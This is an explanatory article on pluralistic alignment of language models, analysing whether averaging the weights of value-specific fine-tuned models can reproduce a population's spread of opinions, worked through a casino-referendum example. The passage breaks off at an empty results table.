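# Which form of pluralism merged value models can deliver

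## Three forms of pluralism and how weights are merged

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment that deals with disagreement between people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually finish training by having people compare the model's answers, then tuning the model towards the preferred ones. They commonly pool everyone's judgements into one target, which may match nobody's views on politics, religion or what to build in a town centre. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the differences between people's views.

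Weight merging is a way to combine several groups' values in one model that takes less computation than most. A developer trains a separate copy of one parent model on each group's values, then averages the copies' corresponding weights. The result is a single model of the same size as each copy, and it needs no further training. Whether the merge is pluralistic depends on the kind of pluralism and on whether "the merge" means one average fixed for everyone or the whole range of averages that the copies allow.

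In a hypothetical example, a town asks its residents whether to allow a casino, and they can answer "allow", "allow with limits" or "refuse". The town has two groups of equal size. The shares of the three answers are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 in group A, and 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80 in group B. The shares for the whole town are therefore 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405.

### What a pluralistic model would do

The usual definitions come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. In its notation, M is a model, x is a question and y is an answer.

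Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x, a model is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. One long response can contain the whole set. For the casino, that response would have to present the case for allowing it, for allowing it with limits and for refusing it.

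The window depends on whom one asks. If group A were the whole town, only one resident in a hundred would refuse, and refusal might no longer count as reasonable. So a test of Overton pluralism needs a list of views that real people hold or find defensible, and a check that the reply covers them. A badly drawn window can cause a problem that Sorensen and colleagues call false balance.

Steerable pluralism means that a model takes a perspective on request. In the notation M(x, a), a is an attribute such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and the response must faithfully reflect it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also places personalisation here, since a personalised model takes on the values of one user. In the town, a user who asks for group A's view should get the case for the casino, and one who asks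 for group B's view should get the case against. But 19 per cent of each group want limits. When the attribute is a population and not a doctrine, faithfulness could mean reflecting the group's majority view or its full spread of answers, so a tester has to specify which.

The evidence for steering must come from outside the model. It is easy to show that a prompt changes the output, but harder to show that it moves the output towards what the group believes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, stresses this difference.

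A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population G if, for a given question, it is as likely to give each answer as G is. For example, Ziems and colleagues say that if 70 per cent of people hold an opinion, the model should produce that opinion 70 per cent of the time. Asked about the casino a thousand times, the model should answer "allow" about 405 times, "allow with limits" 190 times and "refuse" 405 times, given that the groups are equally large. If group A made up 70 per cent of the town, the targets would be about 563, 190 and 247. A claim of distributional pluralism is therefore meaningless without a stated reference population, the people whose answers define the target.

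Testing this third property requires comparing survey frequencies with the model's frequencies. One can estimate the model's frequencies by reading off the probabilities of the first word, sampling many answers and counting them, or asking the model to state percentages, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that these are different quantities. A perfect match is also not always desirable. Sorensen and colleagues object to their own definition because a model that met it would express a harmful opinion a tenth of the time if a tenth of the population held it. They also report that ordinary alignment training tends to narrow a model's spread of answers, which works against this form of pluralism in particular.

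Research has covered Overton pluralism much less than the other two forms. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that state both an objective and an empirical human reference. Some of these have more than one objective, so they sorted them into 38 entries, of which 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

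Both distributional tests and many steering tests come down to comparing two lists of probabilities. The simplest measure is total variation. It adds up the absolute differences between the lists and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

If a model answers the casino question 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, its differences from the town are 0.105, 0.21 and 0.105. These sum to 0.42, and the total variation is half of that, 0.21. This means 21 of every hundred answers would have to change for the model to match the town.

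Jensen-Shannon divergence works with ratios instead of differences. It starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which measures how badly Q predicts answers drawn from P. That quantity becomes infinite as soon as Q gives zero probability to an answer that P contains. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing each list with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

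JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, both range from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). For the model above, the divergence from the town is 0.039 and the distance is 0.20, so confusing the two would be misleading.

Suppose a user asks a model to speak for group A, whose real answers are split 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Six possible models compare with the group as follows.

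| Model's answers (allow, limits, refuse) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.81, 0.19, 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.60, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.405, 0.19, 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.47 |
| 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

A model that assigns its three possible answers probabilities of 0.81, 0.19 and 0 has dropped refusal, yet its total variation distance is as small as that of a model that keeps all three. The Jensen-Shannon distance reflects the loss, but only weakly. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise testers to check separately for missing answers rather than rely on a single score.

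They also propose a steering score, which is the model's distance from the group before the instruction minus its distance after. If the model starts from the town's mix, its total variation distance from group A is 0.395. A model that moves only part of the way, to 0.60, 0.19 and 0.21, scores 0.195. A model that answers "allow" every time, ignoring group A's dissenters, gets the same score. A positive score therefore shows movement in the right direction, but cannot by itself distinguish a model that moves too little from one that exaggerates the group's majority view.

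Averaging over a whole population can also hide errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two options and two groups of equal weight. People in one group choose the first option with probability 0.8, and people in the other with probability 0.2. The model reverses these probabilities, giving 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model average 0.5 for each option, so the total variation distance between them is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

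This can happen because a population's distribution is the sum of its groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share, and many different sets of groups produce the same sum. In the casino town, a model that gave group B's answers when asked for group A's, and group A's when asked for group B's, would match the town's distribution exactly but be 0.79 away from each group's. A model that ignored the request and always gave the distribution 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405 would also match the town exactly, but be 0.395 away from both groups. Matching a population's distribution is therefore little evidence that a model can be steered towards the groups within it.

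### From one parent to several value models

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model has billions of them. Pretraining sets these weights by training the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then briefly continues training on a narrower task. Developers can start from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and fine-tune several copies separately.

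The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every candidate next word. A logit can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For logits of 4.38, 2.94 and 0, the powers are roughly 80, 19 and 1, and dividing by their total gives 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, which are group A's answers. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

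To teach a model a group's values, developers collect triples, each containing a prompt, a response that people preferred and one they liked less. They can use the triples to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response by how much the group would like it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise its expected reward. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the reward minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is the parent and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages departures from the parent. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, pursues the same goal using the triples without a separate reward model.

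In the town, a developer would run this twice from the same parent, once with group A's judgements and once with group B's. The two resulting models are the ingredient models for a merge.

### Averaging the weights

Let θ₁, θ₂ and so on stand for the full lists of weights of the ingredient models. The merged model has the weights

θ = Σ λᵢ θᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Each λᵢ is a merge coefficient, the share of one ingredient in the average. If a weight is 0.30 in group A's model and 0.10 in group B's, coefficients of one half each give a merged weight of 0.20, while three quarters for A and one quarter for B give 0.25. The same calculation applies to every other weight. Xu and colleagues write the formula as the parent plus a weighted sum of each ingredient's changes from the parent, which gives the same model because the coefficients sum to one.

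The term "soup" comes from *Model soups* (2022), which averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models and often produced a better model that needed no extra computation to run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to preferences by training each model on a different reward. For example, they trained one summarising model on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy.

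Because a network is highly non-linear, the average of two good sets of weights can be useless. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains one reason, which is that the order of the hidden units inside a layer is arbitrary. If one shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match, the network computes the same function. A layer with only ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two models trained separately from scratch will almost certainly have different orderings, so averaging their weights blends units that do unrelated jobs. Models with a common pretrained parent inherit its ordering, so each unit in one still corresponds to the unit in the same position in the other.

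Researchers test for this by measuring the error at points along the straight line between two sets of weights. If the error stays flat, the models have linear mode connectivity; if it rises in the middle, there is a barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of each of several image-recognition networks, trained the copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on the line between them. When the copies were trained separately from the start, all but the smallest network had a barrier, with errors in the middle as high as random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared enough early training, which was the first 3 per cent for ResNet-20 and about 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50.

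Starting from the same random weights is therefore not enough, and the models need a shared history of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) reached the same conclusion in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even with an identical random start. The fine-tuned models were also closer together. On a set of clip-art images, two fine-tuned models lay 178 units apart in weight space, and two models trained from scratch lay 822 apart. According to Song and Zheng, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss surface. For equal L, this bound would be about 21 times larger for the models trained from scratch.

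Newer work has relaxed this condition but not removed it. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) learned how to rearrange the internals of independently trained language models so that they lined up before merging. For Pythia models of a billion parameters, plain averaging produced a loss barrier of 4.60, which means that at the worst point between the two models, the correct next word gets about a hundredth of the probability the original models gave it. Alignment reduced the barrier to 0.23. The barrier after alignment was significantly higher for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, so merging models with a common parent remains safer.

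Starting from the same weights does not guarantee that models will average well, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) acknowledges while defending averaging as a promising method for language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can end up in a small number of separate low-loss regions, which correspond to different ways of solving the task. *LEMUR* (2026) trained two controllers for a simulated running robot from the same initial weights, each for a teacher with somewhat different priorities, and no average of the two was an adequate compromise. That experiment has little to do with language. However, Rame and colleagues got good averages on a locomotion task when the models they averaged came from a pretrained controller, which suggests that the pretraining made the difference.

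The length of fine-tuning also affects how well models merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) tested several model families and merging methods, and the best merges came from ingredients that stopped training well before their individual performance peaked. Late in training, a model mostly memorises difficult examples, which changes its weights in idiosyncratic ways that conflict with the changes in other models. *Model Merging* (2026) adds a geometric reason. After one pass over the data, an ingredient's change from the parent points exactly in the direction that improves its task, and further passes move it away from that direction.

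A developer who wants a value model to express group A's views strongly will train it for longer, but longer training makes it merge less well. Xu and colleagues also argue that when two values rank the same responses in opposite order, training pulls the weights in incompatible directions and weakens linear mode connectivity, even when the models share a starting point. The casino town is close to the hardest case for merging because its two groups hold opposite views.

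### One merge or a family of merges

The formula θ = Σ λᵢ θᵢ describes two different things, depending on what one does with the coefficients.

If a developer chooses the merging coefficients once, say one half for each group, and releases the result, that is a fixed merge, with one set of weights for every question and every user. If the developer keeps the ingredients and leaves the coefficients open, the result is a merge family, the continuous range of models from pure group A to pure group B. Rame and colleagues designed their procedure to use a merge family. They train one ingredient per reward, test many coefficient settings on a validation set, and keep the setting that scores best on a particular user's reward. Choosing the coefficients requires no new training. To cover two rewards in steps of a tenth, merging needs two training runs, while the older method needs eleven because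 it trains a new model for each weighting of the rewards. Both methods are meant to find models on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot gain on one objective without losing on another.

The distinction between a merge family and a fixed merge matters a good deal for steerable pluralism because it determines how a resident can steer the model. In a merge family, the attribute a in M(x, a) can set the coefficients, so a resident who wants group A's view gets the model with λ = (1, 0). That model is just group A's ingredient, unchanged by merging. Merging contributes the models with intermediate coefficients, which serve people who want some of each group's view. In a fixed merge, the coefficients are already set, so a resident can request group A's view only through the prompt. If the model follows that request well, the success is due to its ability to follow instructions.

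With a family of merged models, someone must also decide how often to choose the coefficients. The obvious rule sets them equal to the user's priorities, so that someone who cares equally about helpfulness and harmlessness gets half of each. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) shows that this rule falls short even when the user's priorities are settled, because the best coefficients vary with the prompt. A risky question, for example, needs more weight on the cautious model than a harmless one does. In the paper's experiments, an oracle that could see the rewards picked the best coefficients for each prompt. For one set of priorities over three objectives, this raised the combined score by 7.3 per cent on an assistant dataset and by 19.2 per cent on a summarising one. For each prompt, the oracle still applied one set of coefficients to the whole network. According to *Evolutionary Soups*, the gap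 is probably larger for merges whose coefficients can also differ from layer to layer.

Sorensen and colleagues see a use for merging in the trade-off steerable benchmark, one of the kinds of benchmark they define alongside the three kinds of pluralistic model. This benchmark takes a set of functions f, each of which combines several objectives into one score differently, and measures how well the model does on each f after someone has steered it towards that f. They list model soups among the promising procedures for this benchmark, along with custom instructions and methods that intervene while the model is writing. The total score is the sum of f(M_f), where M_f is the model steered towards f. A merge family can supply a separate model for each f, while a fixed merge puts the same model into every term.

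The benchmark also assumes that objectives can be traded against each other at some rate. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers who believe in plural values deny this. A merge coefficient requires the same assumption, because it sets the rate at which one group's model is traded for another's.

Their paper does not list merging as a route to Overton or distributional pluralism, and it warns that one model may be unable to satisfy all the definitions at once, giving these two as an example. The casino case shows why they conflict. A model that sets out all three positions in every reply covers the Overton window. But it gives the same reply all 1,000 times, while the distributional target is 405 replies in favour, 190 for limits and 405 against.

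## Theory of what averaged weights do to a distribution of answers

Distributional pluralism sets a numerical target, so one can calculate in advance whether a merge should reach it. A population's answers are an arithmetic average of its groups' answers, but averaging the weights of similar models roughly averages their logits, which amounts to a geometric average of their probabilities. The two averages can differ widely. In the casino town, the geometric average gives more than half of the answers to "allow with limits", which fewer than one in five residents want.

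### Arithmetic and geometric averages of opinion

Suppose group k makes up a share αₖ of the population and gives answer y with probability Pₖ(y). The population as a whole then gives that answer with probability

P_lin(y) = Σ αₖ Pₖ(y)

Statisticians call this a linear pool. It is just a head count, which for the town gives 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405. To sample from it, one picks a group at random in proportion to its size and lets only that group answer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) therefore equates it with a random dictatorship.

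The formula works for any components and any weights that sum to one. But as Wu and Bodhwani stress, the result describes a real population only if each person belongs to exactly one group and the weights match the groups' shares of the population. If a developer trained one model on a town's parents and another on its churchgoers, some residents would belong to both groups and some to neither, so the pool would not describe any real population. No choice of weights can recover an answer that none of the components gives.

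A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

P_log(y) = (1/Z) Π Pₖ(y)^αₖ

Z is the sum of these products over all the answers, and dividing by it makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a logarithmic pool averages log-probabilities. A model's logits are its log-probabilities plus a constant that cancels in the softmax. Averaging several models' logits and applying the softmax therefore gives exactly a logarithmic pool.

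In the casino town, group A's logits are 4.38, 2.94 and 0, and group B's are 0, 2.94 and 4.38. Their averages are 2.19, 2.94 and 2.19. The softmax turns these averages into the shares in the last row below.

| | Allow | Allow with limits | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Group B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.2425 | 0.515 | 0.2425 |

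The total variation distance between the two pools is 0.325. Of a thousand answers from the logarithmic pool, 515 would favour limits, compared with 190 of a thousand from the residents.

The compromise wins because neither group rules it out. The geometric mean of 0.19 and 0.19 is 0.19, while that of 0.80 and 0.01 is only 0.089, far below the arithmetic mean of 0.405. The three geometric means add up to 0.369, and dividing by that total raises the compromise's share to 0.515. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that the total can never exceed one, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. So an answer that every group gives equally often always gains share in a logarithmic pool, unless the groups also agree about all the other answers. Razafindralambo and colleagues liken the linear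 pool to a logical "or" and the logarithmic pool to a logical "and".

The effect is stronger when the groups reject each other's answers more firmly. If each group gave the other's favourite a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and added the difference to its own favourite, the linear pool would stay at 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405, but the compromise's share of the logarithmic pool would rise to 0.91.

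Minorities lose more than majorities. If group A made up 70 per cent of the town, 24.7 per cent of residents would refuse the casino, but a logarithmic pool with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give refusal only 8.4 per cent.

Forecasters often choose logarithmic pools to combine evidence from different experts, but the property that makes the pools useful for this makes them a poor way to represent a population. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example with two experts and three possible outcomes. One expert assigns 0.04 per cent to the first outcome and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The other expert does the same, but with the second outcome as the unlikely one. If each has found strong evidence against one outcome, the third is almost certain, and the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6 per cent. The casino numbers have the same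 structure, since group A almost excludes refusal and group B almost excludes full permission. But the groups are not experts with partial evidence about one hidden fact, and a distributional model has to count the residents who would refuse.

A developer who needs one answer for everybody may still prefer the logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues score a pool for each member by the average log-probability that the member's own distribution gives to answers drawn from the pool. In the casino town, the logarithmic pool scores −2.03 for each group and the linear pool −2.27, so both groups do better with the compromise. Lee and colleagues also prove that replacing the members' own distributions with a linear pool can never help one member without hurting another, whereas with three or more answers some logarithmic pools help everyone. These properties suit a committee's decision, but a survey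 should report how the groups are split.

### From averaged weights to averaged logits

The step from weights to outputs comes from a lemma by Rame and colleagues. Let f(θ) be some output of a network with weights θ on a fixed prompt. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two ingredient models, d = θ₁ − θ₂ the difference between them, and θ_m = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ the merge. The first ingredient then lies at θ_m + λd and the second at θ_m − (1 − λ)d. If g is the slope of f at the merge, calculus gives

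f(θ₁) = f(θ_m) + λ g·d + error

f(θ₂) = f(θ_m) − (1 − λ) g·d + error

Multiply the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then add them. The slope terms cancel, which leaves

(1 − λ) f(θ₁) + λ f(θ₂) = f(θ_m) + error

The merged model's output is close to the average of the ingredients' outputs. The error grows with the square of the distance between the ingredients, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

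This lemma alone is not enough to determine which pool a merge produces, because it holds for any smooth output, including the probabilities themselves. When the ingredients give similar answers, the two pools are nearly equal. If two groups say yes with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the linear pool is 0.550 and the logarithmic pool is 0.551. In the casino town the pools are 0.325 apart, so it matters which output stays closer to a straight line as the weights move from one model to the other.

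Logits are the better candidate. The softmax bends whatever goes into it, since probabilities flatten out near zero and one, and logits have no such limits. In one case the answer is exact. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, consider models that differ only in their last layer, which multiplies a list of internal values h by a matrix W to produce the logits. Merging two such models gives

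(½W_A + ½W_B)h = ½W_A h + ½W_B h

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' logits. This holds no matter how far apart the matrices are, so a casino merge of this type would give exactly 0.2425, 0.515 and 0.2425. Developers usually fine-tune deeper layers as well, and then the logarithmic pool only approximates the merged model's distribution.

How closely averaging weights approximates averaging predictions is an empirical question, and most of the evidence concerns scores, not answer shares. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods using two image-captioning models, each trained on a different measure of word overlap with human captions. The results were similar enough for them to suggest that this approximation is why merging works, although averaging the predictions scored higher and took twice as much computation to run. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports a closer match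 for value models, networks that estimate how much reward a text will earn and so can guide another model's writing. Merging the value models gave nearly the same results as averaging their estimates in a trade-off involving harmlessness. Merging did better for one of the two types of value model tested in a trade-off involving summaries, and averaging the estimates did slightly better for the other type in one involving humour.

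*BUMP* (2026) provides evidence that averaging weights is not the same as averaging logits. It combines a merged model's logits with those of one of the ingredients, and the combination was more accurate than either logit averaging or weight averaging alone. If the merged logits were exactly an average of the ingredients' logits, the combination would be another average of the same two sets and could not beat the best such average. The merged model must therefore have contained something that no average of the two sets of logits did.

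The approximation gets worse as the ingredients move apart in weight space, and similar values do not guarantee similar weights. Merging failed in the running-robot experiment from *LEMUR* even though the two teachers had similar priorities, with one weighting two objectives 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Opposed values add to the risk, and Rame and colleagues expect merging to do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic. A model that departs from the logarithmic pool for this reason is not especially likely to match the linear pool, and may simply be a bad model.

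Some authors use "product of experts" as another name for a logarithmic pool of answers, but *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (Bui, Le Van and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to weights. The paper treats each ingredient as a probability distribution over the possible values of the merged weights, multiplies these distributions, and takes the peak of the product as the merged model. If the distributions are bell curves of equal width, the peak is the plain average.

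Their product yields one set of weights and contains no probabilities of answers. It justifies averaging, but predicting what the merged model will say still requires the step from weights to logits. Bui and colleagues argue against the bell curve. When they merged seven image models, large deviations between the merged model and the originals were more common than they would be under a bell curve, so they propose a distribution with heavier tails, which leads to a different merging rule.

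### Tuning the coefficients

A developer might try to correct the pool by choosing unequal coefficients. For a single yes-or-no question, some choice of coefficients always makes the pool match the population. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the models' log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. As the coefficient on group A's model goes from 0 to 1, the pooled log odds move steadily from group B's value to group A's, passing through every value in between, including the one that matches the population.

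A coefficient that matches the population on one question can fail to match it on another. Suppose group A says yes to question 1 with probability 0.99 and to question 2 with probability 0.5, while group B has the two probabilities swapped. If the groups are equal in size, the population says yes to each question with probability 0.745. The log odds are 4.60 for 0.99, 0 for 0.5 and 1.07 for 0.745. Matching the population therefore requires a coefficient on A of 1.07/4.60, or about 0.23, on question 1 and about 0.77 on question 2.

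| Coefficient on group A's model | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.745 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.745 |
| Population | 0.745 | 0.745 |

A fixed merge has to use one coefficient for both questions, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

With three answers, a logarithmic pool can fail to match a linear mixture on even a single question. Every linear mixture of the two casino groups gives "allow with limits" a share of 0.19, whatever the groups' sizes, but a logarithmic pool of both groups always gives it more. No coefficient brings the pool closer to the evenly divided town than a total variation distance of about 0.28. Getting that close takes a coefficient of 0.64 on one group, which leaves the other group's favourite answer with a share of only 0.12.

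Setting new coefficients for each question removes part of the problem, but only for someone who already knows the target. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a similar issue for an algorithm that learns how much weight to give each forecaster. If the algorithm had the forecasts before choosing its weights, it could make a logarithmic pool match a linear one. With forecasts of 90 and 50 per cent, for example, a weight of about 0.39 on the first gives 70 per cent, the arithmetic mean. They therefore require the algorithm to choose its weights first. Likewise, if a developer uses survey results to set the coefficients for every question, the survey supplies the population's distribution and the merge only reproduces it.

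### Answers that go together

A model can match the population on every question separately and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose the town also considers a racecourse. Each member of group A says yes to the casino and yes to the racecourse independently, each with probability 0.9, and for group B both probabilities are 0.1. In either group, the chance of one yes and one no is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so 18 per cent of residents want one venue without the other.

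At equal weights, the linear and logarithmic pools both give yes a probability of 0.5 on each question, which is correct. But a model that answers the questions one after the other, using the same pool each time, gives a mixed pair half the time. Its answers would suggest that half the town likes racecourses and dislikes casinos, or the other way round.

A linear pool can avoid this by updating its weights. It starts with a half on each group. Once the first answer is yes, the speaker probably belongs to group A, and Bayes' rule raises that group's weight to

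(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The probability of a second yes is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 18 per cent of pairs are mixed, which is the correct share. Picking one group at random to answer both questions has the same effect.

In a logarithmic pool, even treating the two answers as a unit does not reduce the share of mixed pairs. Suppose group A gives yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no with probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and group B has the same probabilities in reverse order. The geometric mean is 0.09 for all four pairs, so each has a probability of 0.25 after normalisation, and mixed pairs again make up 50 per cent.

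A merged model's coefficients stay fixed throughout a conversation, so its first answer does not shift them towards the group that would have given that answer. The ingredient models might still adapt to earlier turns, which could restore some consistency between answers. The same issue arises within a single long reply, where each sentence should fit the view expressed in earlier ones.

### The best model for an averaged reward

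One might suspect that the compromise is a side effect of merging, and that a developer with more computing power could avoid it by training one model on both groups' rewards. The mathematics of the usual training goal shows otherwise. For a given prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward for response y, π_ref is the parent model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

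π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

with Z again chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the training goal turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model. Its probabilities are the parent's, each multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward.

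Now give the two groups' rewards the weights w_A and w_B, which sum to one. The best model for the combined reward is proportional to

π_ref exp((w_A R_A + w_B R_B)/β) = [π_ref exp(R_A/β)]^w_A × [π_ref exp(R_B/β)]^w_B

Each square bracket is, up to a constant, the best model for one group. The best model for the averaged reward is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the groups' models, or logarithmic pool. In the casino town with equal weights, perfect training on the averaged reward would also end at 0.2425, 0.515 and 0.2425. Merging approximates this procedure with less compute, and where it succeeds it has the same target.

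The geometric mean comes from the KL penalty, not from averaging rewards in itself. Shi and colleagues derive the optimum for several other penalties, including the forward KL divergence, which swaps π and π_ref. With that penalty and a parent that gave the three casino answers equal probability, the compromise answer would get about 96 per cent of the probability.

A chi-squared penalty, which penalizes the squared relative change from the parent, would produce the linear pool as long as both ingredients kept some probability on every answer. But Shi and colleagues advise against chi-squared because it lets training push an answer's probability to zero, and then nobody can recover from the ingredient how strongly the group disliked that answer. They prove that with penalties of this type, any rule for combining the ingredients can fail by an arbitrarily large margin.

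A single network can still easily represent the town's true distribution, by producing logits of 0.757, 0 and 0.757. The obstacle for merging is the rule that combines the ingredients and the goal they were trained on. Razafindralambo and colleagues set out how different goals lead to different pools. Among all distributions Q, the linear pool has the smallest average KL(Pₖ‖Q), and the logarithmic pool has the smallest average KL(Q‖Pₖ). The averages for the casino town, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

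| | Average KL(Pₖ‖Q) | Average KL(Q‖Pₖ) |
|---|---|---|
| Q is the linear pool | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Q is the logarithmic pool | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The left column's measure penalises Q for putting too little probability on answers that a group gives, and the right column's penalises it for putting probability on answers that a group avoids. Ordinary training on a sample of the whole town's answers minimises the left measure, up to a constant. Training a single model on survey data therefore moves it towards the linear pool.

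### Merging compared with averaging logits directly

If the best model for an averaged reward is a geometric mean of the ingredients, one can compute that mean directly without merging. Shi and colleagues do this in their method, multi-objective decoding. At each step, every ingredient assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the prompt and the text so far. The method takes the weighted average of the log-probabilities and picks the word with the highest result. The ingredients can have different sizes as long as they divide text into the same units, but all of them have to run for every word.

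The method is itself an approximation, because the theory concerns whole responses and the method works word by word. Suppose both groups are equally likely to begin a response with X or with Y. After X, they agree on how to continue. After Y, there are two possible endings, to which group A gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and group B gives 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the log-probabilities word by word gives X and Y equal shares. A geometric mean over whole responses gives X 62.5 per cent, because the disagreement over how to continue after Y lowers Y's share.

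Merging has a guarantee of its own, though only under strong assumptions. Rame and colleagues suppose that each reward falls off with the square of the distance from its own best weights. If each reward's rate of decline is the same in every direction, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some average of the ingredients is the best model. If the rates differ by direction, the best average may fall short. Suppose two groups would each lose the same amount of reward, Δ, by getting the other's model instead of their own. When the rewards are weighted equally, the bound on the shortfall is 0.03Δ if the two rewards' rates never differ by more than a factor of 2, and 0.17Δ if they can differ by a factor of 10.

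Shi and colleagues prove that without such assumptions the guarantee no longer holds. Their counterexample has three answers and three rewards, and each reward is 1 for a different answer and 0 for the others. The parent gives every answer the same probability, and β is 1. The network has three internal units. Ingredient i uses only unit i, with a weight of 1 into the unit and a weight of 1 from it to answer i, so its logits are 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest.

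In a merge, both of those weights shrink to the coefficient λᵢ. The signal passes through both in turn, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃², whereas averaging the logits would have given λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Suppose a user gives the three rewards weights of 0, ⅓ and ⅔. The best logits are then t, t + ⅓ and t + ⅔ for some number t, which cannot be negative because the merged logits are squares. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits, which add up to at least √0 + √⅓ + √⅔ ≈ 1.39. But coefficients must sum to one, so no merge of these models is optimal for this user.

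The theorem shows that merging can miss the optimum, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. In this example, a merge with coefficients of 0, ⅓ and ⅔ is only 0.04 from the optimum in total variation.

In another example, Shi and colleagues show that merging depends on how a network stores its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. A language model relates words to each other through the product of two matrices, so reversing the signs in both leaves its output unchanged. They did this in the last two layers of a model trained for relevance, then combined it with one trained for factual accuracy. The change doesn't affect logit averaging, which uses only the models' predictions, but it made merging noticeably worse. Models fine-tuned from a common parent should rarely differ in this way, so the example is of little relevance to ordinary merges.

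In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. They scored the responses to 2,000 prompts with existing reward models. With the three models weighted equally, averaging the logits gave an average reward of 0.44, which was 12.8 per cent higher than the 0.39 from merging the weights.

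| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
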